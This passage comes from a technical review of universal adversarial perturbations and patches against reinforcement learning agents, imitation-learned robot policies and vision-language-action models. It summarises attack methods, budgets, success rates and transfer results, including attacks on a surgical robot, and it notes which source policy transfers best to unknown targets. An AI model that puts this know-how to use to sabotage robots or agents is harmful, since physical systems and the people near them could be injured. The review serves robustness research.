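$$y'=x+u+\delta=y+u$$

and δ has dropped out. An agent at position 5 with δ = 1 and an agent at position 6 with δ = 0 get the same reading now, and will get the same readings forever if they take the same actions. No amount of memory can separate the two cases. The agent would need some other information, such as its true starting position or the rewards it is earning.

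A small change to the system makes δ visible. If x′ = 0.9x + u, the position drifts towards zero on its own, and the drift depends on the true position:

$$y'=0.9\,y+u+0.1\,\delta\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad\delta=10\,(y'-0.9\,y-u)$$

For example, an agent at position 5 with δ = 1 reads 6. If it does nothing, it moves to 4.5 and reads 5.5. Without a perturbation, the reading would drop from 6 to 5.4. Multiplying the difference of 0.1 by 10 gives δ = 1. More generally, if x′ = ax + u, two noiseless readings give two equations for the unknowns x and δ, with a unique solution unless a = 1.

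Real readings are noisy, and the factor of 10 also multiplies the noise. If each reading has an independent error with standard deviation σ, one estimate of δ has an error of about 13σ. The average of 100 successive estimates has an error of about 0.17σ, so an agent with a long memory can average out the noise as long as δ stays constant. The agent also needs an accurate model of how the system moves.

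Memory alone does not give a policy such an estimate. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots, recurrent policies trained without attacks were not reliably more robust than memoryless ones. One likely reason is that δ is always zero in ordinary training, so the policy gains nothing by learning to estimate it. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) describes how an agent can keep a probability for each possible true state and update it with Bayes' rule after each observation. For a universal perturbation, the agent would keep a probability for each combination of state and δ. This requires a model of the possible attacks, which is one reason training against them matters.

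Subtracting its estimate also makes a policy vulnerable to a change in the perturbation. If the policy has correctly estimated δ = ε and the attacker then switches to −ε, the corrected reading is wrong by 2ε, twice the error of a policy that makes no correction.

### Fixed and changing parameters in robust control

Robust control has long distinguished between an unknown that stays fixed and one that can change at every step. The same distinction applies in research on robust Markov decision processes, although that work usually concerns uncertain transition probabilities, such as those of a robot whose exact mass is unknown, and the agent observes the true state.

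Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, compare two models of an adversary, "nature", that chooses the transition probabilities. In the first it chooses once, and in the second it can choose again at every step. The controller's discounted cost is never higher in the first model, by the same inclusion argument as for δ, but that model seems to be harder to solve. For the controllers they consider, which use only the current state and time, the gap between the two discounted costs shrinks to zero as the episode gets longer.

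That result does not carry over to universal perturbations. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) state in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* that fixed and changing uncertainty are equivalent when the policy has no memory and the uncertainty is "rectangular", meaning that nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. A universal perturbation is not rectangular because the same δ applies in every state.

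*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a simple example of what can then happen. An agent moves between two states and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. Wherever the agent is, nature can send it to either state or randomize between them. By alternating, nature makes the agent move at every step and earn nothing, but any constant choice leaves the agent with a positive return. The alternating attack has the same advantage at k = 1.5.

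Without rectangularity, computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy can also be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Grand-Clément's proof concerns transition probabilities and does not show that the worst δ is hard to find. But a universal attacker, unlike the state-dependent adversary, can't optimise state by state.

The same notes give an example of how much memory can help. From a starting state, one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, after which the agent returns to the start. Nature decides in advance which action is the good one. The best worst-case strategy for a memoryless policy is to choose at random every time, which gives a discounted return of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. A policy with memory can choose at random once, observe the result and choose correctly from then on, for a return of 4.29. If nature can switch the actions at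 every visit, past outcomes don't show which action is good now, and the best guaranteed return is again 2.37. Memory helps when the good action is fixed because the first outcome reveals it, just as two readings reveal δ when x′ = 0.9x + u.

Many real disturbances fall between these extremes. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) allows an uncertain parameter of the environment to change by at most a fixed amount per step, which is the same idea as temporal coupling. For the system x′ = 0.9x + u, the two-reading estimate is useful only if δ changes slowly enough. If δ changes to δ′ between the readings, the estimate is 10δ′ − 9δ, which differs from δ′ by nine times the change. Ignoring the attack leaves an error of at most ε, so the correction has a smaller worst-case error only if the per-step limit ε̄ is below ε/9. At ε̄ = ε/5, the usual setting in the experiments by Liang and colleagues,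 the corrected reading could be wrong by 1.8ε.

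## Experiments on reinforcement learning agents

A DQN agent picks the action with the highest score, much as a classifier picks a label. An attacker can therefore use the algorithms for universal perturbations almost unchanged, replacing photographs with recorded game frames. Experiments are needed to measure how much return the agent loses.

### One mask per action

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, computed a separate perturbation, or mask, for each action that a game allows. The mask for action a maximises the average log-probability of that action over recorded observations:

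$$\max_{\|\delta_a\|_\infty<\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[\log\pi(a\mid o_t+\delta_a,\;o_{t-1},\,o_{t-2},\,o_{t-3})\big]$$

A further term keeps the mask's ℓ2 norm small. The data were 10,000 observations of the agent's own play. The attacker adds the mask only to the newest frame, because Hussenot and colleagues assumed that an attacker can alter incoming frames but not those already in the agent's memory. At each step of the attack, a second policy picks an action and the attacker adds the mask for that action. Each mask is meant to work on any observation, but the sequence of masks is a perturbation that changes over time and has only a few possible values.

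The experiments tested whether the masks could make a DQN agent play like Rainbow, a stronger agent, in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. If the attacked agent's return rises to Rainbow's, the attacker controls the agent's whole behaviour, not just isolated moves. With budgets of at least 0.04 on the 0–1 scale, the return reached Rainbow's, and the masks could turn more than 99% of actions into the attacker's chosen ones. A weaker setting achieved 85%, which was not enough to match Rainbow's return.

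FGSM, which computes a new gradient for each frame, reached at most about 75% on Space Invaders and never matched Rainbow's return. A per-input attack should do at least as well as a fixed mask if both are optimized equally thoroughly, but FGSM takes only one gradient step, while the masks are fully optimized. This comparison is an exception to the account of Schott and colleagues, who describe universal attacks on policies as less effective because they are not fitted to each observation.

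### One perturbation for the rest of an episode

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng et al., 2019) used a single perturbation instead of a set. The attack averages the gradient over the first k frames of an episode, computes one perturbation from that average and adds it to every later frame. In Pong, ten frames were enough for a strong attack. In the driving simulator TORCS, ten were too few but 60 worked reasonably well, and in the driving game Enduro, 160 worked better than 60. Random noise had little effect in TORCS.

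Xiao and colleagues ranked the first k frames by how much the Q-values varied across actions. A perturbation computed from the 20% with the most variation did more damage than one computed from the 20% with the least. This experiment is better evidence than their proof that attacking high-variance states reduces the agent's return more, because the proof assumes that a wrong action reduces the return more in those states. That assumption can fail. For example, the Q-values 10, 10 and 0 have a high variance, yet switching between the first two actions doesn't reduce the return.

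An attacker without access to the network's weights can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each pixel's value and reading the network's outputs. This takes 14,112 queries for an 84-by-84-pixel image. Xiao and colleagues reduced the number to between about 1,200 and 6,000 by concentrating on areas where the first few samples showed large gradients. A universal attack needs these queries only for the frames used to compute the perturbation, while a frame-by-frame attack needs them throughout the game.

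### Perturbations computed before the game

The attack of Xiao and colleagues still requires a new calculation during every episode. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) did the whole calculation before the game started. They attacked agents that play Breakout, Freeway and Pong, trained with DQN and with PPO and A2C, two methods that learn a policy and a critic together.

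The attacker knows the agent's weights and records one episode of its play. From this recording, the attacker keeps only the critical states, where the choice of action matters most. A state s counts as critical if

$$\mathrm{Var}_{a}\big[\mathrm{softmax}\,Q(s,a)\big]\;\ge\;\beta$$

where β is the average of the left-hand side over the episode. With three actions, softmax values of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have a variance of 0.16, while 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 have a variance of only 0.0004. The attacker then runs the original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on the critical states, adding up DeepFool pushes until 95% of the actions change or the algorithm reaches its iteration limit.

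The agent's input is a stack of four frames, so a perturbation can be universal in two ways. UAP-S is the same for every state but has a different pattern for each of the four positions in the stack. UAP-O puts the same pattern on every frame, so it is a universal perturbation in the strict sense. UAP-S works without access to the agent's memory if every decision uses four new frames, because the attacker can then cycle through the four patterns. If successive stacks overlap, a frame moves from one position to the next and would need a new pattern each time.

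UAP-O is harder to compute. Let w₁ to w₄ be the parts of DeepFool's direction that belong to the four frames. UAP-O replaces each part with their average, w̄. In the linear approximation, its step then covers only a fraction

$$\frac{4\,\|\bar w\|_2^2}{\|w_1\|_2^2+\|w_2\|_2^2+\|w_3\|_2^2+\|w_4\|_2^2}$$

of the distance to the decision boundary. The fraction is 1 if the four parts are identical and 0 if they cancel out. Cancellation is likely where the policy reads velocity from the differences between frames. This may be why UAP-O took almost four times as long to compute for the DQN agent in Pong.

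A third attack computes the averaged gradient of Xiao and colleagues once, from the recorded episode, and reuses it in all later episodes. The table shows returns averaged over ten episodes for DQN agents at a budget of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale. Returns in Pong range from −21 to 21.

| Attack | Return in Pong | Return in Freeway | Computation before the game (Pong) | Computation during the game (Pong) |
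|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 34.0 | – | – |
| FGSM, new for each state | −21.0 | 0.0 | – | 1.3 ms per state |
| Averaged gradient, new for each episode | −20.0 | 2.0 | – | 5.3 s per episode |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 2.1 | 36 s | 0.027 ms per state |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 4.0 | 138 s | 0.027 ms per state |
| Averaged gradient, reused in all episodes | −21.0 | 0.5 | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms per state |

At a budget of 0.01, every attack destroyed the performance of every agent in all three games, except the PPO agent in Freeway. Random noise caused no significant drop. This budget is about 2.5 grey levels out of 255, a quarter of what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed on ImageNet. UAP-S cut the return by more than half in every setting at budgets of 0.004 and above, and UAP-O was effective from 0.006. There was little difference between how easily DQN agents and those trained with policy-based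 methods could be attacked, whereas DQN agents had seemed easier to attack in the 2017 experiments of Huang and colleagues.

FGSM is fast enough to attack an agent playing Pong, so speed alone does not favour the universal attacks. It needs only 1.3 milliseconds, and the attacker has about 16 between frames. But FGSM needs the complete stack of frames to compute a gradient, and by then the agent has already stored the older ones, so the attacker would have to rewrite the agent's memory. The attack that computes a new averaged gradient in each episode is too slow, because the agent would pass through about 100 states on average before the perturbation was ready.

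### Continuous control and the critic

Tekgul and Marchal also attacked PPO agents for Walker2d and Humanoid, two simulated walking robots. These policies receive readings such as joint angles and velocities instead of images, and they output a real number for each motor. Without a list of actions to score, there are no Q-values to attack. The attacker therefore looks for a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate by at least a fixed amount α in most recorded states:

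$$V(s+\delta)+\alpha<V(s)$$

Attacks of this kind, including FGSM, which also used the critic, needed a budget of about 0.2 to be effective. FGSM did the most damage on Humanoid, while the universal perturbation did more damage on Walker2d at budgets of 0.12 and above.

The critic is a poor target because it doesn't choose the actions. If the critic relies mainly on the robot's height and the policy mainly on its tilt, a perturbation that lowers the height reading makes the critic predict a fall but barely changes how the robot moves. The perturbation does harm only to the extent that it also changes the policy's output.

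For the Atari agents trained with PPO and A2C, the attacker had also copied the critic, and a budget of 0.01 was usually enough. This may be because a policy and its critic often share their lower layers, so a pattern that disturbs one tends to disturb the other. Tekgul and Marchal suggest attacking the policy directly, by maximising the total variation distance between its action probabilities with and without δ, but leave this for future work. The figure of 0.2 is therefore weak evidence that walking policies are robust. It also can't be compared with a pixel budget, because it applies to readings in different units.

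### An agent with recurrent memory

DreamerV3 is an agent with recurrent memory that learns a model of its environment. Its policy and critic both take the memory's internal state as input. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked trained DreamerV3 agents on three tasks: Pong, the survival game Crafter, and walker walk, in which a simulated robot walks using only camera images. The budget was 24/255, or 0.094 on the 0–1 scale, more than nine times the 0.01 that was enough against the Atari agents. The attacks started at step 200 of episodes lasting up to 1,000 steps.

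| Attack | Perturbation | Loss of return, walker walk | Loss of return, Pong | Loss of return, Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAP-RL | Universal | 23.25% | 14.29% | 29.70% |
| MAD | New for each frame | 1.84% | 66.67% | 19.80% |
| PA-AD | New for each frame | 17.38% | 19.05% | 19.80% |
| Illusory | New for each frame | 16.50% | 23.81% | 19.80% |
| DAPGD | New for each frame | 18.79% | 9.52% | 9.90% |
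| CIVA | New for each frame, within a fixed subspace | 26.07% | 85.71% | 29.70% |

These percentages understate the harm because the agent plays the first 200 steps undisturbed. On walker walk, the universal perturbation lowered the score by 221 points, from 952 to 731. If the agent normally earns points at a steady rate, it lost about 29% of what it would have earned after the attack began. In Pong, the same type of attack only lowered the score from 21 to 18.

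The universal perturbation did more damage than all four ordinary frame-by-frame attacks on walker walk and Crafter, but less than three of them in Pong. A frame-by-frame attacker could also have used the same perturbation on every frame, so a weaker result from such an attack points to a poor search or an unsuitable objective. MAD, for example, searches for the perturbation that changes the action probabilities most. On walker walk it changed them about three quarters as much as the universal perturbation did, measured by average KL divergence, but caused only a twelfth of the loss. As Wang and colleagues describe it, MAD also starts each search at δ = 0, where the clean and attacked probabilities are identical. The gradient of their divergence is zero there, so it gives no useful direction for the first step.

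Wang and colleagues based their own attack, CIVA, on an analysis much like the one Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used on classifiers. They took 600 frames of unattacked play, used PGD on each frame to find a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate, and stacked the perturbations in a matrix with 12,288 columns, one for each pixel value. In its singular value decomposition, 28 to 40 directions, depending on the task, accounted for 95% of the perturbations' total squared length. CIVA keeps the first 32 directions. At each frame, it searches for the best combination of these and averages the result with the previous one, so that the perturbation changes slowly. On walker walk, the perturbation changed by an average of 0.65 grey levels per pixel from one frame to the next, with a budget of 24.

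Replacing the subspace with one spanned by 32 random directions cut the loss on walker walk from 26.07% to 6.90%, while PGD on the critic without any subspace reached 12.61%. The agent evidently has a small set of sensitive directions that stay useful from frame to frame, as the geometric accounts of universal perturbations predict. The evidence is indirect, though. The 600 frames came from one run and probably looked alike, which would itself make their perturbations similar. Wang and colleagues also did not test a constant perturbation taken from the subspace.

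They argue that recurrent memory weakens frame-by-frame attacks by averaging out perturbations that change quickly. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument about PA-AD, whose perturbations do not depend on earlier ones. However, FGSM also ignores earlier perturbations, and it performed relatively well in that paper's white-box tests. In the DreamerV3 experiments, CIVA's averaging made the attack harder to notice but not stronger. Removing it nearly tripled the change between frames and slightly increased the loss of return, to 26.84%.

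Each result averages only five episodes, and Wang and colleagues report no measure of spread. All six Pong averages under attack are whole numbers, although the mean of five whole-number scores is a whole number only about one time in five. The five games under each attack may have been nearly identical, in which case they amount to fewer than five independent tests.

The results show that memory doesn't make an agent immune to a universal perturbation, but not how much it helps, because there was no comparison agent without memory. DreamerV3 lost far less in Pong than the DQN agents had, even at a much larger budget, but the two experiments also differ in the agents' training, the image format, the starting point of the attack and the attack method. Wang and colleagues wrote their own universal attack, which maximises the change in action probabilities and does not use DeepFool or select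 critical states. A fairer test would train the same agent with and without recurrent memory. Comparing a constant δ with one that alternates in sign would then show whether the agent uses its memory to correct for a constant error.

### Sensitive directions shared across states and games

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, tested how well a perturbation computed for one state works in others. Korkmaz took a random state from one episode, found a small perturbation that changed the agent's action there, and added the same perturbation to every state of another episode. The agents were trained with a variant of DQN on six Atari games. All perturbations were scaled to an ℓ2 norm at which random noise has little effect. Harm was measured on a scale where 0% is the agent's normal score and 100% is the score it would get by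 always taking the worst action.

| Game | New direction in every state | One direction from another episode of the same game | One direction from a different game | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 64.6% | 76.4% | 49.6% | 7.8% |
| RoadRunner | 82.1% | 96.1% | 81.6% | 2.7% |
| JamesBond | 9.8% | 61.2% | 91.0% | 3.8% |
| CrazyClimber | 75.0% | 98.0% | 99.3% | 5.4% |
| TimePilot | 81.5% | 51.7% | 31.2% | 3.1% |
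| Pong | 99.5% | 100% | 94.6% | 4.5% |

In five of the six games, one fixed direction computed from a single state did more harm than a new direction computed for every state, although the difference in Pong was negligible. The frame-by-frame attack pushes the agent towards whichever other action is easiest to cause, which may not be a harmful one. In JamesBond, it caused a different action in every state, while the fixed direction kept pushing the agent towards one action that stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. In CrazyClimber, the fixed direction left the agent stuck where almost any other action would have freed it.

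These favoured actions resemble the dominant labels of classifiers, and in a linear policy they arise in the same way, from a constant change to each score. If an attacker adds a multiple of one action's weight vector to every state, that action's score rises the most, provided that the weight vectors of different actions are similar in length and not too closely aligned. A large enough multiple makes the policy choose that action in every state, and the return falls if the action is bad in many important states. Korkmaz proves a version of this result. The effect was only partial in the trained agents, where the favoured action or actions accounted for between 18.5% (TimePilot) and 70.8% (CrazyClimber) of changed actions.

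The results depend on how the attacker computes the direction. Those in the table come from a method that favours sparse perturbations, which alter relatively few pixels. With the better-known method of Carlini and Wagner, a direction from the same game caused only 1.9% harm in JamesBond and 11.8% in BankHeist. Directions from a different game caused less than 4% in three of the six games, no more than random noise did. Some sensitive directions evidently carry over between states and games, but not every perturbation that works in one state does.

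Korkmaz concludes that the games share non-robust features, which the agents learn to use. Directions computed on ordinary agents also harmed adversarially trained ones, which fits this view. The networks' early layers might instead amplify the same kinds of pattern in every game, as Khrulkov and Oseledets found for classifiers. Atari agents usually receive images in the same small greyscale format, which would encourage such similarities. The random-noise control shows that the direction of a perturbation matters, but it does not distinguish between the two explanations.

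### A weakness inherited from classifiers

Some of the most direct evidence that policies share the weakness of classifiers comes from applying the same method to both. Hussenot and colleagues applied their method for computing masks to the image classifier VGG-16, using 80 photographs and the target label "tiger shark". The classifier gave that label to 88% of the test images. Conversely, Tekgul and Marchal adapted an algorithm designed for image classifiers to game-playing agents with only small changes.

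Tekgul and Marchal also found a reason to expect less damage outside simple games. When they computed an averaged-gradient perturbation for VGG-16, it fooled the network on at most 30% of ImageNet images, compared with 78% for the original universal algorithm. In the Atari games, the two kinds of attack had been about equally effective. They attribute this to the games, where successive states are closely related and episodes are similar, so even a crude perturbation fitted to one recorded episode works in the next.

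This similarity can't be the whole explanation, because some of Korkmaz's directions also worked in games with very different screens. But all of these agents choose from a short list of actions by comparing scores, so they resemble classifiers closely. The experiments on walking robots and DreamerV3 show that universal perturbations can also harm policies that differ more from classifiers. However, the attack on the critic and the small number of runs make it hard to say whether these policies are less vulnerable or the attacks were weaker.

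## Experiments on robot policies learned from demonstrations

Some attacks on reward-trained agents rely on a critic. Cloned policies usually have no critic, but the attacker can use the policy's training loss instead. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) added one δ to all the camera images in a set of demonstrations and adjusted it to raise this loss, which moves the policy's actions away from the demonstrator's. They then added the same δ to every camera image while the policy controlled simulated robots.

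### Five algorithms and three tasks

They attacked policies from five imitation algorithms:

- Vanilla behavioural cloning maps an observation directly to an action.
- LSTM-GMM adds recurrent memory and outputs a probability distribution with several peaks, since people may do the same thing in different ways.
- Implicit behavioural cloning (IBC) scores many candidate actions and takes the best one.
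- Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of actions.
- VQ-BET uses a transformer to choose from a learned set of short action sequences, then makes small corrections.

In the task Lift, a robot arm raises a cube from a table. In Can, it moves a soda can into a small bin, and in Square, it fits a square nut over a rod. The policies receive images from a front camera and a wrist camera, along with the arm's position readings, which the attacker leaves unchanged. The perturbation budget was 16/256, or 0.0625 on the 0–1 scale, about six times the budget that was enough against most of the Atari agents. Each figure in the table is a success rate over 150 trials, 50 for each of three random seeds.

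| Algorithm | Lift, clean | Lift, attacked | Can, clean | Can, attacked | Square, clean | Square, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla cloning | 97% | 7% | 76% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% | 0% | 90% | 5% | 51% | 0% |
| IBC | 76% | 69% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% | 47% | 97% | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| VQ-BET | 100% | 41% | 97% | 1% | 59% | 2% |

The attacker fitted δ only to images from undisturbed demonstrations, but δ kept working after the first errors had moved the robot away from the states in those demonstrations. For these tasks, at least, the resulting shift in the distribution of observations did not protect the policy.

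The figures for Diffusion Policy and VQ-BET on Lift are rough averages. Diffusion Policy's success rate under attack had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points across the three seeds. With 50 trials per seed, the standard deviation would have been about 7 points if every seed had the same true rate, so the attack evidently worked far better for some seeds than for others.

Harder tasks leave less room for error. In the earlier control example, a constant error in the position reading moved the agent's resting point by the same amount. If δ makes a policy misjudge positions by 1 cm, a gripper with 2 cm to spare still closes around the cube, but a nut with 2 mm to spare misses the rod. Can and Square also have more stages that can go wrong. Without an attack, Diffusion Policy does almost as well on Square as on Lift, so clean success rates don't show how small the margin is.

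Random noise within the same budget had little effect on most policies. Diffusion Policy still succeeded in at least 96% of trials on every task, so the direction of the perturbation matters here too. The noise is a slightly too weak control, because its ℓ2 norm is about 1.7 times smaller than that of a perturbation with every pixel at its limit. Noise alone did, however, cut LSTM-GMM's success rate on Lift from 95% to 41%. LSTM-GMM was the only one of the five policies with recurrent memory, and the optimised δ reduced its success rate to between 0% and 5% on all three tasks. The policy evidently did not learn to use its memory to estimate a constant error and subtract it.

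### Are implicit policies more robust?

Kalra and colleagues conclude that implicit policies (IBC and Diffusion Policy) withstand universal perturbations better than explicit ones. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one algorithm, IBC, on one easy task, Lift. IBC lost only 7 points on Lift, but it almost never succeeded on Can or Square even without an attack, so those tasks can't show whether it is robust. Diffusion Policy did about as well on Lift as VQ-BET, an explicit method, since the 6-point difference between them is small compared with the variation between seeds. It failed almost completely on Can and Square.

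They suggest that IBC gains some redundancy from comparing many candidate actions, while Diffusion Policy feeds the same perturbed image into every refinement step, so the errors all go in the same direction. The attack on IBC may also have been weak. It raises a training loss that compares the demonstrator's action with sampled alternatives, and a higher loss need not change which action the policy's search finds. Perturbations computed on the other four algorithms left IBC at 77% to 79% on Lift, but this is little evidence of robustness, because perturbations from other algorithms also left vanilla cloning, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BET at 93% or more on that task. A better test would use an implicit policy that performs well on all three tasks and an attack that targets its final choice of action.

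### Transfer between algorithms

Kalra and colleagues also applied each perturbation to policies with other weights, trained with the same algorithm or a different one. On Lift, the perturbations lost most of their effect. A Diffusion Policy had a 97% success rate under perturbations from another Diffusion Policy, compared with 47% under the white-box attack, and perturbations from one VQ-BET policy had no effect on another. Among transfers between different algorithms on Lift, LSTM-GMM's success rate dropped the most, to 11%, but random noise accounts for much of that drop.

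Transfer was much stronger on the harder tasks. The table leaves out IBC because of its low clean success.

| Target policy | Can, random noise | Can, δ from the same algorithm | Can, δ from Diffusion Policy | Square, random noise | Square, δ from the same algorithm | Square, δ from Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla cloning | 72% | 2% | 1% | 64% | 7% | 4% |
| LSTM-GMM | 83% | 48% | 11% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
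| Diffusion Policy | 99% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 12% | 12% |
| VQ-BET | 93% | 30% | 50% | 68% | 10% | 22% |

Perturbations computed on Diffusion Policy were about as effective against vanilla cloning as those computed on vanilla cloning itself, and more effective against LSTM-GMM on Can. Perturbations computed on vanilla cloning transferred less well to Diffusion Policy, which kept success rates of 31% on Can and 93% on Square. An attacker who doesn't know the target's algorithm would therefore do best to compute δ on a Diffusion Policy.

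All five algorithms used a ResNet-18 image encoder, which may explain part of the transfer. Kalra and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the encoder, the loss or the behaviour the task requires. Training the same algorithm with different encoders would help separate these possible causes.

### Fixed perturbations and new ones for every frame

*Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) compared a single fixed perturbation with a new perturbation for each observation, testing both on the same policies with 50 runs per condition. On Lift, with demonstrations from skilled operators, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 80% of runs under the fixed perturbation and 62% under the changing one. When the attacker aimed for a particular wrong action, the success rates were 94% and 2%. On Can, where the success rate without an attack was 92%, the fixed perturbation reduced it to 8–10% and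 the changing one to 0–2%. On the hardest tasks, both attacks reduced success to almost zero, so the comparison can't show which is stronger there.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, made the comparison on a real surgical robot operating on artificial tissue. They tested ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0, a large model that also takes written instructions. Learned telesurgery policies are not yet in clinical use. In the debridement task, the robot removes a piece of foam that stands in for dead tissue, and in the suturing task it inserts a needle. The attacker knows the policy's weights and alters the video stream as it travels over the network. Each figure is the number of successes in ten trials.

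| Task and policy | Clean | Random noise | Fixed perturbation | New perturbation for each frame (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debridement, ACT | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Debridement, Diffusion Policy | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Debridement, π0 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Suturing, ACT | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Suturing, Diffusion Policy | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Suturing, π0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Ten trials are too few to say much about any single row, but the totals differ clearly. The policies succeeded in 43 of 60 clean trials, 40 with random noise, 17 with a fixed perturbation and none with PGD. The fixed perturbation is weaker than PGD on these policies, as expected of a universal attack compared with a state-dependent one, but it still does serious harm.

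However, PGD is far slower than adding a stored perturbation, which took 0.1 milliseconds. PGD took about a tenth of a second per image against ACT, three seconds against π0 and almost five against Diffusion Policy. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of debridement under attack and pressed a key when something looked wrong. On average, they noticed PGD after 1.8 seconds, because the calculation visibly slowed the video, and the fixed perturbation after 6.3 seconds. In both cases, the gripper was about 12 mm off course by the time they noticed. PGD could therefore be less practical against a supervised robot, despite its stronger results in the table.

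Jin and colleagues also tried to push a chosen joint in a chosen direction. Neither method gave much control. The fixed perturbation shifted the joint's motion by at most 0.7% in the intended direction, and PGD sometimes shifted it the wrong way. In the Atari experiments, a small set of fixed masks could control almost every action, but those agents chose from only a short list of actions. A third method, a trained generator that mimics changes in lighting, produced shifts of up to 4.6%. It had no hard limit on the size of its changes, so its results are not comparable with those of the other two.

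The fixed perturbation transferred poorly from ACT to π0 on suturing, and from debridement to suturing on π0. Kalra and colleagues found more transfer on their harder tasks, possibly because their five algorithms all used the same type of image encoder, whereas π0 builds on a large pretrained vision-language model and ACT does not.

### Patches that transfer between vision-language-action models

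Vision-language-action models, such as π0, take camera images and an instruction like "put the bowl on the plate" and output the robot's movements. Most universal attacks on them use visible patches or objects.

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed a patch on one open model, OpenVLA, and tested it on other models. The patch covers about 5% of the image and is optimized to shift the model's internal image features and draw attention away from the objects that matter for the instruction. These effects don't depend on a particular wrong movement, which should help the patch work across tasks and models.

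Lu and colleagues ran their tests in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks, and repeated each task ten times. They computed one patch with simulated images and another with images from real robots. They label the results for the second patch "physical", but they ran those tests in the simulator too.

| Target model | Clean success | Patch from simulated images | Patch from real images |
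|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all groups | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per group | 97% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92% | 86% | 83.5% |

The OpenVLA-OFT models are fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA, so they are closely related to the source model. π0 has a different architecture and training data, and the patches lowered its success rate by only 6 to 8.5 points. The patch is therefore universal across tasks, but how well it transfers to another model depends on how closely that model is related to the source. On a real robot, Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each and every attacked run failed, but the trial is too small to give a useful failure rate.

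### How much harm any patch does

A visible patch can disturb a robot just by being there, because it covers part of the scene and looks unlike anything in the training data. Two later papers include controls for this. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares patches showing an ordinary picture before and after optimization. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares an optimized patch with a random one on FastWAM and LaWAM, which belong to a newer type of policy that also predicts how the scene will change. Liu and colleagues computed their patch on FastWAM, so the LaWAM result comes from a transfer attack, while the other three results come from white-box attacks. All figures are success rates on LIBERO.

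| Policy | No patch | Ordinary or random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 79.2% | 0% |
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 36.75% |

A random patch accounted for more than half of the total drop in success on FastWAM, but only about a tenth on LaWAM. Without this control, the drop in success can therefore greatly overstate the effect of optimizing the patch. Han and colleagues also tested Lu and colleagues' patch on π0-FAST, a variant of π0. It left success at 74%, only about five points lower than with the ordinary picture. Other attacks that rely on transfer, such as EDPA, may also work poorly on unfamiliar architectures.

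Han and colleagues avoided the transfer problem by querying the target model itself. Their search needs only the model's predicted actions, and the patches still look like ordinary pictures. With about 200,000 queries per patch, these attacks reduced task success to 14% on OpenVLA and 0% on π0-FAST. A real robot arm stopped when a printed patch came into view, resumed its task when the patch was removed, and stopped again when the patch returned. This ties the failure to the patch, but the demonstration covered only one task and included no ordinary picture for comparison.

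Liu and colleagues placed their patch under an object that the robot had to handle. The attacker could choose which part of the task to disrupt by moving the same patch under a different object. An ordinary universal perturbation does not allow this choice because it has no location in the scene.

### Patches fitted to the start of an episode

An attacker may see only the beginning of a task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) fits a patch to the first 10 to 40 frames of an episode and keeps it fixed for the rest. This is the patch version of Xiao and colleagues' attack on game-playing agents. The attacker places the patch where the model's attention is strongest, then changes its content to disrupt how the model locates the named objects and to distort the arm's path.

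OpenVLA failed in an average of 59% of LIBERO episodes with ten frames and 81% with thirty. These rates include episodes that would have failed anyway. In Han and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of episodes without a patch and 39.5% with a patch showing an ordinary picture. On the spatial-relations tasks, the failure rate was 33% with ten frames, not much above the 27% with the ordinary picture, although the two patches were placed differently. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak result to short, constrained movements, which let the robot correct small deviations. Using more frames doesn't always make the attack more effective, because the patch then has less of the episode left to affect.

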